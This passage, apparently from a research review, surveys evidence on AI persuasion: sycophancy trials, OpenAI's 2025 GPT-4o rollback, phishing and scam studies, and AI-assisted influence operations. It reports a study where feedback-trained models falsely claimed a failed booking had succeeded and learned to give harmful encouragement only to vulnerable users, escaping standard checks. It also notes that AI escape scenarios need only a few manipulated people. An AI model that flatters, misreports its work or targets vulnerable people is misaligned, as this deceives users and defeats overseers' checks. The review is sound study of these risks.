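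Many people would expect a chatbot that remembers its users to have more influence over them. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to an AI about their relationships on five consecutive days. Some people's AI had summaries of their earlier conversations, others' had a profile based on a long questionnaire, and the rest used an AI that had no information about them.

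All three groups felt closer to the AI as the week went on and became more inclined to take its advice. Personalisation made almost no difference to closeness. After the first session, people with personalised versions were less inclined to take the advice, perhaps because the personalisation felt intrusive. By the end, participants were more comfortable asking the AI for advice than asking friends or experts. Akbulut and colleagues had no group that went without AI, so some of these changes could come from answering the same questions every day. They also note that an AI drawing on someone's emails or calendar might have different effects.

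Kirk and colleagues likewise found that giving the AI a memory mostly made no difference. So far, emotional ties seem to depend more on repeated contact than on what the AI knows about the person. Personal details similarly added little to political persuasion.

### Agreement as a source of influence

Chatbots can also attract people by agreeing with them. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them at the expense of truth. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 leading models and found that they endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, choosing only posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the writer in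 51% of these cases.

In one of the team's experiments, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with either a sycophantic AI or a non-sycophantic one. After just one conversation, those who got the sycophantic AI were about one point surer on a seven-point scale that they had been right, and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the AI more and were more willing to use it again.

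Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks. Most of them discussed personal matters every other day with an AI that was sycophantic, neutral or challenging, and the rest used no AI. Compared with people who had the neutral AI, those with the sycophantic one became more inclined to seek advice from the AI rather than from close friends and family, though they still slightly preferred people. They felt increasingly understood by the AI, even though it kept no memory between conversations.

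They also rated their social lives as less satisfying, at 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70, although they spent as much time with other people. The difference is small, but it could matter for manipulation if it persisted, because friends are often the ones who tell a person that they are being misled.

A company can easily make a chatbot more sycophantic by accident, as OpenAI discovered in 2025. On 24 April it began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By 27 April the company could see that something was wrong, and the next day it started to restore the previous version. About 500 million people then used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

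OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that, for this update, the company added a score based on how often users clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down to those it uses to reward a model's replies in training. Users sometimes prefer agreeable replies, and OpenAI believes that this score, combined with other changes, weakened the one that had been keeping sycophancy in check. Some expert testers had said before the release that the model seemed slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, and it released the model anyway because its automated tests looked good and the small group of users who tried it liked it.

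*GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* criticises OpenAI for not promising to stop training on such clicks. OpenAI said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. The trial of warm and cold chatbots gives that plan some support, because the versions people liked best at first lost much of their appeal within a month. But a company that measured satisfaction by how often people came back could reward attachment instead.

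### What training on approval can teach a model

Before the GPT-4o episode, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, had tested how far such training could go. They used a small model, Llama 3 8B, and had other AI models play the users, so the experiment shows what can happen rather than what happens with real people. The training repeated a simple cycle:

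1. The model talked to many simulated users.
2. Each user gave the conversation a rating, and the researchers kept the especially good and bad ones as thumbs-up and thumbs-down.
3. The researchers adjusted the model to produce more replies like those that had earned a thumbs-up.
4. The adjusted model talked to a new set of users.

In one setting, the model had to book tickets, but the booking tool failed. Users disliked hearing about the error and couldn't see what the tool had done. After training, the model often claimed that the booking had succeeded or tried to talk the user out of the trip. In another setting, the model acted as a therapist for people who wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. When users rewarded encouragement, it learned to encourage them.

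The researchers then changed the setup so that only 2% of the therapy users rewarded harmful encouragement. The background information about these users hinted that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to recognise them and give them harmful encouragement, while giving everyone else sensible advice. It learned to do this without being told to look for vulnerable people, because treating the two groups differently earned the most approval.

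This comes closer to social hacking than anything in the basic income experiment, because the model found a weakness in particular people and exploited it. It would also be hard to catch. If a model behaved badly with only 2% of users, someone who read 50 random conversations would have about a 36% chance of seeing no bad ones. The manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language. When the researchers used another AI to filter harmful conversations out of the training data, the model sometimes learned subtler forms of manipulation.

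The 2% figure comes from the experiment's design and doesn't measure how many real people are vulnerable. Today's models are far more capable than Llama 3 8B, and companies combine user ratings with many other scores. The GPT-4o update shows that ratings from real users can push a widely used model towards sycophancy, but there is no evidence that the updated model singled out vulnerable people.

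### Reports of delusions

The most disturbing claims about long-term use concern people who develop delusions while talking to a chatbot. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports that the withdrawn update had supported users' delusions. Techyes' *Openai chatgpt sycophancy update what went wrong*, a repost of a news story, mentions a Rolling Stone report on people whose relatives believed they had "awakened" a chatbot that confirmed their religious delusions. Some of those cases began before the update, so the update can't have caused all of them. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* was a response to a New York Times article about chatbot answers that had sent users "spiraling".

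These accounts are good evidence that chatbots have sometimes agreed with deluded people and encouraged them. They come mainly from journalists and relatives, so they can't show how common the problem is. With 500 million weekly users, a problem affecting one in a million would produce 500 cases, enough for years of news stories, and one affecting one in 10,000 would produce 50,000. The published stories are consistent with either rate. The randomised trials can't tell us which is right either, because a trial of 2,000 people would probably include nobody with a problem that affects one in 10,000.

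The cause is also unclear. A chatbot might start a delusion in someone who would otherwise have stayed well. It might make an existing delusion worse by agreeing with it, or by keeping the person away from friends who would have questioned it. Or the person might have become ill anyway, and the chatbot provided the subject of the delusion, as radio and television did for earlier generations. A single case could fit any of these explanations, particularly when relatives reconstruct it afterwards.

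The experiments on sycophancy make the second possibility plausible, because they show that an agreeable AI makes people more certain they are right. But being more certain about a quarrel with a friend is different from losing touch with reality. To find out whether chatbots cause delusions, researchers would need to know when symptoms began and compare the rate of new cases among heavy users with the rate among similar people who rarely use chatbots.

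Uncertainty about the rate matters less for someone who wants to exploit such people. A persuader that needed only a few devoted helpers could look for users who already believed their chatbot was a conscious being with a mission. But their belief wouldn't guarantee control over them, because people with delusions may be unpredictable and their families often notice.

### Whether attachment makes people easier to persuade

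The trials of companionship and sycophancy don't overturn the result of the eight-week experiment, because they mostly concern a different kind of influence. Velez and colleagues measured whether an AI could move people towards a view that somebody else had chosen and those people didn't already hold. The other trials mostly measured how people felt about the AI, how much they relied on it and whom they would ask for advice. A sycophantic AI usually pushes people further in the direction they were already going. If its owner wanted it to change their minds, it would have to start disagreeing with them, and they might like it less because its approval had attracted them.

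After a month, people who had talked to the warm versions of Llama were about five points out of 100 more inclined to believe that AI really is conscious, though most still thought it was not. In a separate group, a single conversation made no detectable difference to people's beliefs. Repetition may have mattered, but the researchers did not randomly assign people to these groups, and the single-conversation group answered the final survey a month later, when any effect could have faded. The warm versions also claimed to have emotions and experiences, which gave people a reason to change their minds, though a bad one.

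Few studies have tested whether affection or trust makes an AI more persuasive on other subjects. In the basic income experiment, people who had trusted the assistant before it began to argue moved by 0.060 standard deviations and the others by 0.021, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the study where students discussed puzzles with an AI, a record of correct answers made the AI much more persuasive when it was wrong, but the students had no emotional tie to it. A direct test would give some people a warm companion and others a cold assistant for several months, then have both AIs argue for the same unwelcome conclusion.

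The eight-week experiment also leaves open what happens when users ask an AI for advice on the issue it is trying to influence, as the politician does with the trusted AI adviser. The AI then doesn't need to wait for a chance to raise the issue or keep its answer to two sentences, and the user expects it to have an opinion.

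## Whether AI can move people to act, pay or give access

Most of the results so far concern what people said they thought or felt. But a fraudster, spy or campaign organiser needs people to act, and Mercier points out that people never act on many of the opinions they say they hold.

### Signing a real petition

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, run in September 2025 and March 2026, with 14,779 British adults. Participants rated a real petition, such as one against facial recognition or one for protecting trees, and then chatted with a leading AI model for about seven minutes. Most participants talked to a model that had been instructed to get them to sign without revealing that aim. The rest chatted about something neutral, such as recycling.

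Everyone then had the chance to sign. The researchers counted a signature only if the person entered their name and email address on a separate website, agreed to receive emails from the organisation behind the petition, and pressed the button.

The AI raised petition signing by 12.8 percentage points in 2025 and by 19.7 points in 2026. The difference doesn't show how much AI improved, because the later experiment also used new instructions and some new petitions. The AI was less successful at getting people to make an effort. In 2025, participants could click up to 100 times to earn money for the organisation, and the AI added only 2.3 clicks on average. Without the petition on child poverty, even that effect could have been due to chance.

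The methods that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. In 2025, telling the AI to supply information about the petition raised support for it by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for other instructions, but both raised signing by about the same amount. In 2026, supplying facts about the issue was the least effective of eight strategies for getting signatures.

| What the AI did (March 2026) | Effect on signing |
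|---|---|
| Chose freely among all the other strategies | +23.7 points |
| Helped people plan when and how they would act | +21.2 points |
| Led people from small commitments to larger ones | +20.6 points |
| Supplied facts about the issue | +16.2 points |

AI beat champion debaters largely by making more factual claims, so its win may be a poor guide to how well it could get people to act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues suggest an explanation: the AI changed opinions mainly among people who had not supported the petition, whereas the extra signatures came mainly from people who already had. Organisers call getting existing supporters to act "mobilisation". The Internet Research Agency did this when it recruited Trump supporters to run rallies for him.

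The researchers also found no correlation between a method's effect on opinions and its effect on signing, but this is weak evidence that the two are unrelated. They compared only 15 combinations of model and instruction in 2025 and eight strategies in 2026, so the true correlation could plausibly be as high as 0.5 on the 2025 data and nearly 0.8 on the 2026 data. The eight strategies were also about equally effective at getting signatures, which would make any correlation hard to detect. The result for factual information is more convincing because it appeared in both experiments.

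### Giving away part of a pound

In their contest between AI and human experts, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues also tested how well each could raise money for charity. They recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. The canvassers and Claude Opus 4.6 each held typed conversations of about ten minutes with members of the public, who could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. The researchers instructed Claude to explain what donations achieve.

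Compared with an unrelated conversation, the AI raised the average gift by about 21p (21.3% of the bonus), and the canvassers raised it by about 7p (6.6% of the bonus). The AI persuaded six more people in every hundred to give than the canvassers did, and its donors gave about 13p more each.

In September 2026, about four and a half months later, the researchers offered the same people a new £1 bonus and the same choice. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on this new decision. That result would disappoint a charity that relies on regular donors, but it would hardly matter to a swindler who already had the victim's money.

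Asking people to donate a £1 bonus is a fair way to compare two persuaders, since both made the same request, although these canvassers would normally have spoken to people in person. It is much weaker evidence about large sums. Participants had only just been given the money, could lose no more than a pound, and didn't have to take out a bank card. Some may have donated to be agreeable because it cost them so little.

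The 2025 petition experiment gives a little evidence about the effect of higher stakes, because its bonuses ranged from 50p to £4. The AI increased donations by 8p on average, and by 12p among people with £2 or £4 to give, which was still only around 4% of their bonus. The Save the Children result doesn't show that an AI could persuade people to give up a fifth of their savings. No ethics committee would approve an experiment to test that, so the evidence on large sums has to come from real fraud.

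### A request from a new friend

Romance-baiting is a fraud in which someone befriends or courts a stranger online for weeks, then steers them into a fake investment. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 145 people who had worked in such operations in Southeast Asia, most of them victims of human trafficking. In one operation the researchers mapped, 87% of the staff found targets and chatted with them. Senior staff took over to ask for money.

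All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards said they used ChatGPT in their daily work, mainly to translate messages, polish them and draft replies. None described a fraud that AI ran from start to finish. They said the main obstacle was cost, because forced labour was still cheaper than AI.

Gressel and colleagues then tested whether an AI could do the chatting. For a week, 22 volunteers exchanged WhatsApp messages with two partners they believed to be human. One was human, and the other was an AI system built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. Roughly ten volunteers (46%) did so for the AI and four (18%) for the human. The volunteers reported trusting the AI more, and one called its companionship "almost addictive".

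With so few people, the true gap could be much smaller or larger. The two partners also recommended different apps. The human partners were university employees with six hours of training, and they had far less practice and far less at stake than a real scammer. Still, a 2025 AI was able to pass as a friend for a week and then get some people to do as it asked. Nobody received the same request from a stranger, so the trial doesn't show how much the friendship helped.

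### Why intruders go through people

An organisation can fix a flaw in its software, but it still needs employees who have passwords and read email from outsiders. If an intruder logs in with an employee's password, the computer treats the intruder as that employee. Technical defences also rarely check whether an authorised person's decision is wise, so a bank's software is unlikely to block a payment that someone in the finance department has approved.

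Universities and public bodies publish the names, jobs and addresses of their staff, which an intruder can use to write a believable email. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) quotes an estimate from Barracuda Networks that such personalised emails make up only 0.1% of phishing but are linked to 66% of data breaches. Barracuda sells email security, so it has an interest in a high figure, but the Russian theft of Democratic emails in 2016 also used personalised phishing emails.

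In that theft, the intruders combined social and technical hacking. An AI that was good at both could use whichever was easier at each step. If AI helps companies find and repair flaws in their software, intruders will probably rely even more on manipulating people.

### Trials of AI-written phishing

Researchers test phishing by sending people harmless imitations and counting how many click on the link.

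| Trial | People | Generic email | AI-written email | Email by a human expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Devising and Detecting Phishing Emails* (2024) | 112 | 19–28% clicked | 30–44% | 69–79% |
| Heiding and colleagues (2026) | 101 | 12% | 54% | 54% |
| Czybik and colleagues (2026) | 7,741 | About 4% | 10% | 24% |

In the oldest of these trials, *Devising and Detecting Phishing Emails Using Large Language Models* (2024), people who followed an expert method clearly outperformed GPT-4. In the next, *Evaluating large language models’ ability to automate spear phishing* (2026), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues reported that AI did as well as people. Their system, which relied mainly on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, searched the web for information about each target and then wrote a personalized email. The information it found was accurate in 88% of cases.

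However, each type of email went to only about 25 people, so the AI's true click rate could have been more than 25 percentage points above or below the experts'. The click rates are also probably too high, because participants had signed up for a study and expected marketing emails from it.

Czybik and colleagues ran a far larger trial on the staff of a German university, but the click rates they measured are probably too low. A week before the trial emails started, a message about phishing training told all the staff to delete anything suspicious. The researchers also used small AI models that anyone can run on their own hardware, and these did much worse than a senior researcher who spent seven minutes on each of 100 emails. Neither trial tested the best models of 2026, which would presumably do better.

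Czybik and colleagues say that personalisation almost tripled the click rate. That comparison is somewhat unfair, because most of the generic emails went to staff about whom the researchers had found nothing online, and who may treat email differently. The researchers also sent generic emails to about 600 staff they had found information about, and around 6% of them clicked. Among comparable staff, then, personalisation raised the click rate from about 6% to 10%.

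Even so, personal details helped more here than in the experiments on political persuasion, where they added almost nothing. One likely reason is that mentioning someone's profession in an email suggests that the sender knows them and has a genuine reason to write, but it doesn't strengthen an argument about taxes. More detail didn't always help, though. The staff with the most public information were the least likely to click on the AI's emails, perhaps partly because the models turned long profiles into vaguer messages.

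AI changes the cost of phishing more than its success rate. Each personalised email in the German trial cost about three cents. Heiding and colleagues estimated what this does to a criminal's income:

profit per email = (chance of a click × chance that a click leads to a payment × amount taken) − cost

They assumed that 2.35% of clicks lead to a payment, a figure from ordinary online marketing, and that each payment is worth $136. At their 53.8% click rate for AI, an email brings in about $1.72 on average (0.538 × 0.0235 × $136). It costs about nine cents, including a minute of labour at the world average wage, so the profit is about $98 an hour. A human expert's email brings in almost the same amount but takes half an hour to write, so the profit is about $1.20 an hour.

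These profits are probably too high, because the calculation leaves out the time it takes to turn a click into money. If only 10% of people clicked, as in Germany, the AI's profit would fall to about $14 an hour. Criminals would also have to build the system, which Heiding and colleagues estimate would cost about $16,000. But phishing could be profitable even if only two or three recipients in a thousand lost money.

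The click rates in these trials are best read as the share of people who get past the first step of an attack. None of the trials measured how many people would have gone on to enter a password, or how often another security check would have made the password useless.

### Borrowed faces and voices

In January 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message that seemed to come from the company's chief financial officer in the UK. It mentioned a secret transaction, and the employee suspected a scam. His doubts went away after he joined a video call with people who looked and sounded like the financial officer and other colleagues. He made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million, or about US$25 million. According to Hong Kong police, everyone else on the call was fake. He discovered the fraud when he checked with head office.

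The police believed that the fraudsters had prepared the footage in advance from existing recordings. If so, the AI only had to imitate the employee's superiors, whose authority persuaded him. It didn't have to argue well or respond to his objections. He was rightly suspicious at first but gave that up because he trusted what he saw, which had been a good check until AI could fake it. We can't infer from one famous case how often such calls succeed, since companies seldom publicise the ones that fail.

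Official figures give a rough idea of the scale of AI-enabled scams. In its first count of complaints that mentioned AI, the FBI recorded 22,364 in 2025, with losses of $893 million, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). Some involved cloned voices, invented social media profiles or fake videos of relatives or public figures. The marketing news site PPC Land puts all losses reported to the same FBI centre that year at $20.9 billion, from about a million complaints. Complaints mentioning AI made up about 2% of all complaints and 4% of losses.

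The average loss was about $40,000 in complaints that mentioned AI and $21,000 across all complaints. This doesn't show that AI makes fraud more lucrative. According to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*, investment scams accounted for $632 million of the AI-related losses, and such scams tend to involve large sums with or without AI.

The FBI warns that its figures for AI may be too low. Victims can report AI only if they notice it, and nobody would notice that a scammer had used ChatGPT to tidy up his English. Many fraud victims report nothing. Fortune's *'What a fool I was'* (2026), an Associated Press investigation, describes a man who lost $800,000 of his retirement savings and was too ashamed to tell most of his family. It puts reported losses from scams of all kinds at a record $15.9 billion, while some estimates of the annual total exceed $500 billion.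 Some victims may also blame AI when none was involved. None of these figures can show how much of the money criminals would have stolen without AI.

### Where deceiving people resembles exploiting software

Phishing resembles an attack on software because each attempt takes little effort and one success can be enough. Suppose an intruder writes to 1,000 employees, and each has a one in 200 chance of giving away a working password. If their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99%. The intruder doesn't need to know which employee it will be. Training that halved each person's risk would still leave the intruder a 92% chance of success.

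But the employees' decisions are not independent. If one of them reports the email, the company can block the sender and warn everybody else. Trying again also helps less with people than with software. Someone who has ignored nine suspicious emails is probably less likely to fall for the tenth than for the first.

A deceived person also gives an intruder less control than a compromised computer does. The Arup employee transferred money because he believed his superiors had asked him to, and he stopped when he learned the truth. The fraudsters did not control him in other ways, and could hardly have persuaded him to change his religion, for example.

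### A few victims or many voters

Fraudsters can also choose their victims. The romance-baiting operations drop people who are poor, sceptical or slow to reply, and spend their time on those who seem lonely and trusting. A fraud that fails with 997 people in 1,000 can still make money, because the fraudster gains from each payment regardless of what the other targets do. The deception only has to last until the victim has paid.

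An election is different because the result depends on the total vote. In 2016, about three voters in every thousand in Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin would have had to switch sides to change the outcome. Phishing could still be profitable at close to that success rate, but an election campaign would also have had to reach nearly all of the 14 million voters in those states. Close to 40,000 of them would have had to switch to the campaign's side and stay there until they voted. The other side would have been trying to win over voters at the same time, and each voter put off by the campaign would have cancelled out one it had won over.

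The two aims therefore call for different evidence. The average effect is the right measure for an election, so the tiny average effect of eight weeks of covert persuasion is good news for democracy. It is not reassuring about fraud, because the average could be tiny even if a few people would hand over their savings. Likewise, billions of dollars in losses to scams do not show that anyone can sway a nation. The two aims can overlap, as they did in the theft of the Democratic emails.

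In many scenarios where an AI escapes or seizes power, it needs to manipulate only a few people, so its task resembles fraud more than winning an election. The resemblance is weaker if the AI needs one particular engineer, because it then can't search for the most trusting person, which a scammer can do.

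## What AI has changed in influence operations since 2016

The Internet Research Agency (IRA) had more than eighty people in its US department alone. They had to write like Americans, sound like many different people and escape detection. Much of their work on Twitter still reached people who already agreed with it. AI has made the writing much cheaper and better. It has helped less with escaping detection, and there is little sign so far that it has solved how to get the right people to pay attention.

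### Staff and language

One writer at the Internet Research Agency (IRA) had a quota of 150 to 200 comments per shift. A language model can write that many in a few minutes, all worded differently. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how people linked to a Russian network called Rybar used ChatGPT to translate posts and write batches of short comments. Accounts on X and Telegram that seemed to belong to people in different parts of the world then posted the comments.

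AI has also removed many of the language mistakes that used to give foreigners away. In 2016, the Russian officers behind Guccifer 2.0 had to search the web for English phrases and came up with "some hundred sheets". In 2026, an Iranian operation used ChatGPT to polish long English articles that real news outlets then published. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that this would have been much harder for such an operation a few years ago (*OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*, 2026).

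AI is less useful for influence operations in languages with little training data. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026) points out that models do much worse in many African languages than in English, and that a grammatical sentence can still get the local politics wrong. But this gives speakers of those languages little protection, because platforms' tools for detecting propaganda are also worse in those languages, and an attacker can write in French or hire a local person.

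Influence operations still need people. OpenAI concluded that a Chinese police campaign against dissidents was "large-scale, resource-intensive and sustained", according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026). In October 2025, OpenAI found that the groups it banned were adding AI to their existing methods rather than designing new ones around it, CyberScoop reported. One Russian group mostly used ChatGPT to write progress reports for its bosses.

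### Escaping detection

Platforms have often caught fake accounts by noticing that they post the same text at the same time. AI can give every account its own style and posting schedule, which makes this kind of detection harder. But operators leave other traces, and many are careless about them.

Alethea's *One Network, Three Ballots* (2026) describes how a Russian operation called Doppelgänger set out in October 2026 to target the US midterm elections. More than 1,000 accounts, most created in bulk on one day, pushed the operation's posts into popular conversations about 80 times a minute, producing an estimated 150,000 reposts in three days. By the next day X had suspended so many of the accounts that only about 38,000 of the reposts remained visible. The accounts reposted without adding any text, which hides them from keyword searches, so better writing wouldn't have helped. Alethea sells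 services against such operations, so it has some interest in finding them, but it also found that the individual posts drew little authentic engagement.

Operators who use a commercial chatbot face a new risk, because the company that runs it can read what they type. OpenAI learned from the Russian group's progress reports what the group had been doing and what it claimed to have achieved. Operators can avoid this by running an openly available model on their own computers, and OpenAI says that China's police strategy emphasises Chinese models of this kind. The best-documented cases may therefore come from the less careful operators. Undiscovered cases could be more successful, but there is no way to know how many there are.

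### Published articles and ignored comments

In 2024, Ben Nimmo, who investigates influence operations for OpenAI, told reporters that AI helps with volume and translation but doesn't solve the main problem, distribution. LAist quotes him as saying that an operator who can't put material in front of people "in a way that seems credible" will struggle. The two campaigns OpenAI exposed in October 2026, in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, suggest he was right.

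The operators of the Iranian campaign invented seven journalists, used ChatGPT to improve their articles and write pitches to editors, and got almost 100 articles into about a dozen outlets between July 2025 and October 2026. They also used ChatGPT to write batches of social media comments in English and Persian. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the comments got relatively few likes, views or replies, while one outlet that ran the articles had nearly two million Facebook followers.

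AI helped to write both the articles and the comments, so the writing probably doesn't explain the difference. The articles had the audience and reputation of a real publication, whereas few people had any reason to notice the accounts that posted the comments. But the two million followers didn't necessarily read the articles, and Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*, notes that the articles often drew few comments or reactions either.

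The Russian campaign mostly tried to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. It set up the Social Research Center, which claimed to study India's relations with the region, and ran it through an invented leader called Mia Clark. The centre's employees were real people who did original research and produced most of what it published, apparently without knowing they were working for Russians. OpenAI compared the centre to a 2020 Russian operation that posed as an independent news outlet, so the method is older than ChatGPT.

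The group also used ChatGPT to make fake leaked documents and write scripts for fake recordings. During protests in Bolivia in May 2026, it released audio of a supposed water company employee saying that the government was about to declare a state of emergency and cut off water to La Paz. The Bolivian government denied this. In Ecuador, the group spread fake recordings of the Ukrainian consul insulting Ecuadorians.

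Its most successful trick, if its own reports are accurate, was an email in which the operators posed as a regional education authority in Peru. The operators said they had told schools to hold events about Ukraine featuring Stepan Bandera, a nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported one such event. After a Polish news story about it, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning Bandera's supporters from entering Poland. The trick did not require AI. As in 2016, the operators did best when they asked a few people to do one specific thing.

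OpenAI rated the Russian campaign 5 and the Iranian one 4 on a six-point scale of how far an operation spreads. Most of the campaigns it tracks score 1 or 2. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that the Iranian comments scored only 2 on their own. These ratings measure spread rather than persuasion. The Bolivian denial is evidence that the recording had spread, but people who saw the denial also heard that the recording was fake. OpenAI also warned that the Russian operators took credit for events they had nothing to do with, so even the people running an operation may misreport its effects.

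### Other campaigns and their reach

Fake social media accounts have had mixed results. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of accounts, probably Chinese, that used ChatGPT to write comments and draw cartoons. One group blamed data centres for Americans' electricity bills, and the other criticised US tariffs and technology policy. Most of their posts got little or no response. OpenAI has an interest in this case, because it depends on data centres and one of the groups had also spread false claims about a leak of ChatGPT users' data. That interest gives it little reason to play down the campaign's success, which makes its finding of failure more believable.

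*Stolen Faces* (Steel, 2026) describes a network that got far more views. At least 293 TikTok and Instagram accounts took videos of real influencers, added AI voices and altered the lip movements so that the influencers seemed to read political scripts, many also written by AI. The videos targeted Canadians during a trade dispute with the United States. Together, 3,201 videos got 22.1 million views between August and November 2026.

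| Campaign | What it produced | Known reach |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese accounts on data centres and tariffs | Comments and cartoons, mainly on X | Little or no response to most posts |
| Iranian fake journalists | Almost 100 articles, plus batches of comments | One outlet had nearly 2 million Facebook followers; the comments drew little response |
| Doppelgänger, October 2026 | About 150,000 reposts | Little authentic engagement |
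| Fake influencers aimed at Canada | 3,201 videos | 22.1 million views |

The Canadian figure works out at about 6,900 views per video, or roughly one view for every two Canadians over three months. That is more than most covert campaigns achieve, but a view may last only a second or two, and one person can account for many. Bots also generate some views. Political Wire's *Russian Bots Manipulate View Counts On Fake Videos* (2026) quotes a Bloomberg report that Russian operators used bots to inflate the view counts of false posts before the midterms. The posts included AI-made clips of Robert De Niro, Julia Roberts and Cher attacking Democrats. Nothing connects those bots to the Canadian network, but view counts have become a worse measure of reach than they were in 2016.

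*Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026) argues that Russia now mostly tries to change what people talk about rather than what they believe. Jackson interviewed two Clemson researchers who had traced made-up stories about Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, from social media to Google searches. If this is Russia's aim, the studies that found no effect of IRA tweets on opinions were measuring a different outcome. But a person who searches for a rumour may be checking whether it is true, so more searches don't show that more people were fooled.

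### Groups of AI personas

All these campaigns relied on people to direct them. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues warn in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025) that AI agents could take over much of that work. They define a malicious AI swarm as a set of agents that keep stable identities and memories, work towards a shared goal while varying what they say, adapt to people's reactions, need little supervision and can operate on several platforms.

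Suppose a government wants people in a town to distrust the coming election. Twenty AI agents join the town's online groups, posing as residents such as a nurse, a retired teacher and a football fan. For months they talk about parking and the local team, remember who is ill and who has lost a job, and learn which members others listen to. Then one of them mentions a problem at a polling station, a second says she heard the same, and a third doubts it at first but is then persuaded. If members object, the agents drop that story and try another.

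The IRA's "Army of Jesus" page also built trust with harmless posts, but it spoke to a crowd, while the swarm would talk to people individually. The swarm would also make one source look like many, and people judge what is normal or true partly by how many others seem to believe it. But twenty agents with one owner should count as one source, like the six reports that reached the politician from a single source.

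Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues distinguish four levels of AI use, which helps to separate what operators already do from what researchers expect.

| Level | What AI does | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted content | Writes, translates or rewords messages for human operators | Common in real campaigns |
| Coordinated personas | Supplies material for invented people whom humans direct | The Iranian journalists come close to this |
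| Adaptive campaign | Several agents change their messages and targets in response to reactions, with less supervision | Researchers have built parts of it; there is no clear evidence of use at scale |
| Goal-revising swarm | The agents also change the campaign's intermediate aims and share out the work | Speculation |

Some of the evidence on the third level comes from a simulation in *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (2025), in which Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues put 50 AI agents on an imitation of Twitter. Ten had instructions to promote a political candidate and a hashtag, and the other 40 played ordinary users, half of whom opposed the candidate's side. In one version the ten knew only their goal, in another they also knew who their teammates were, and in a third they met regularly to review results and vote on tactics.

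Once the ten agents knew who their teammates were, they followed each other more, reposted the same things and wrote more similar messages, much as real propaganda accounts do, although nobody had told them how to coordinate. They coordinated almost as closely as the agents that held votes. An operator might therefore only need to give a group of agents a goal and a list of their teammates.

The simulation shows that AI agents can coordinate, but not that they can influence people, because the ordinary users were also AI. Language models have been poor at predicting which comments real people find convincing. The operatives also made up a fifth of the simulated network, while the IRA supplied about one in every 23,000 items on Facebook. A real swarm could match that share only by targeting small communities, as the swarm in the imagined town does.

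Schroeder, Cha and colleagues also suggest that a swarm could run millions of small experiments and spread whatever worked. It could do this with clicks and shares, which are quick to count, but clicks mostly measure attention, as the IRA's own statistics did. Detecting a one-point difference in persuasion between two arguments takes about 24,600 people, by the calculation given earlier for road tolls. If each person took part in only one test, a million people would be enough for about 40 tests.

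Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues expect teams of people and AI to come before autonomous swarms. In what they call "cyborg" propaganda, AI would draft many versions of a message, and real activists or influencers would post the ones they liked under their own names. This would solve much of the problem of reaching an audience, since these people already have followers. The messages would also be hard to call fake, because the people posting them might sincerely agree with them.

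### The covert experiment on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI personas on real people without telling them. Between late 2024 and early 2025, they posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on the Reddit forum ChangeMyView. For some comments, another AI first guessed the original poster's age, sex, ethnicity, location and politics from their past posts. The forum's users award a "delta" to comments that change their view.

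In a draft paper, the researchers reported that their comments earned deltas three to six times as often as human comments did, and that no users had said they suspected AI was behind the accounts. The researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment only after it was over, and the moderators made it public in April 2025.

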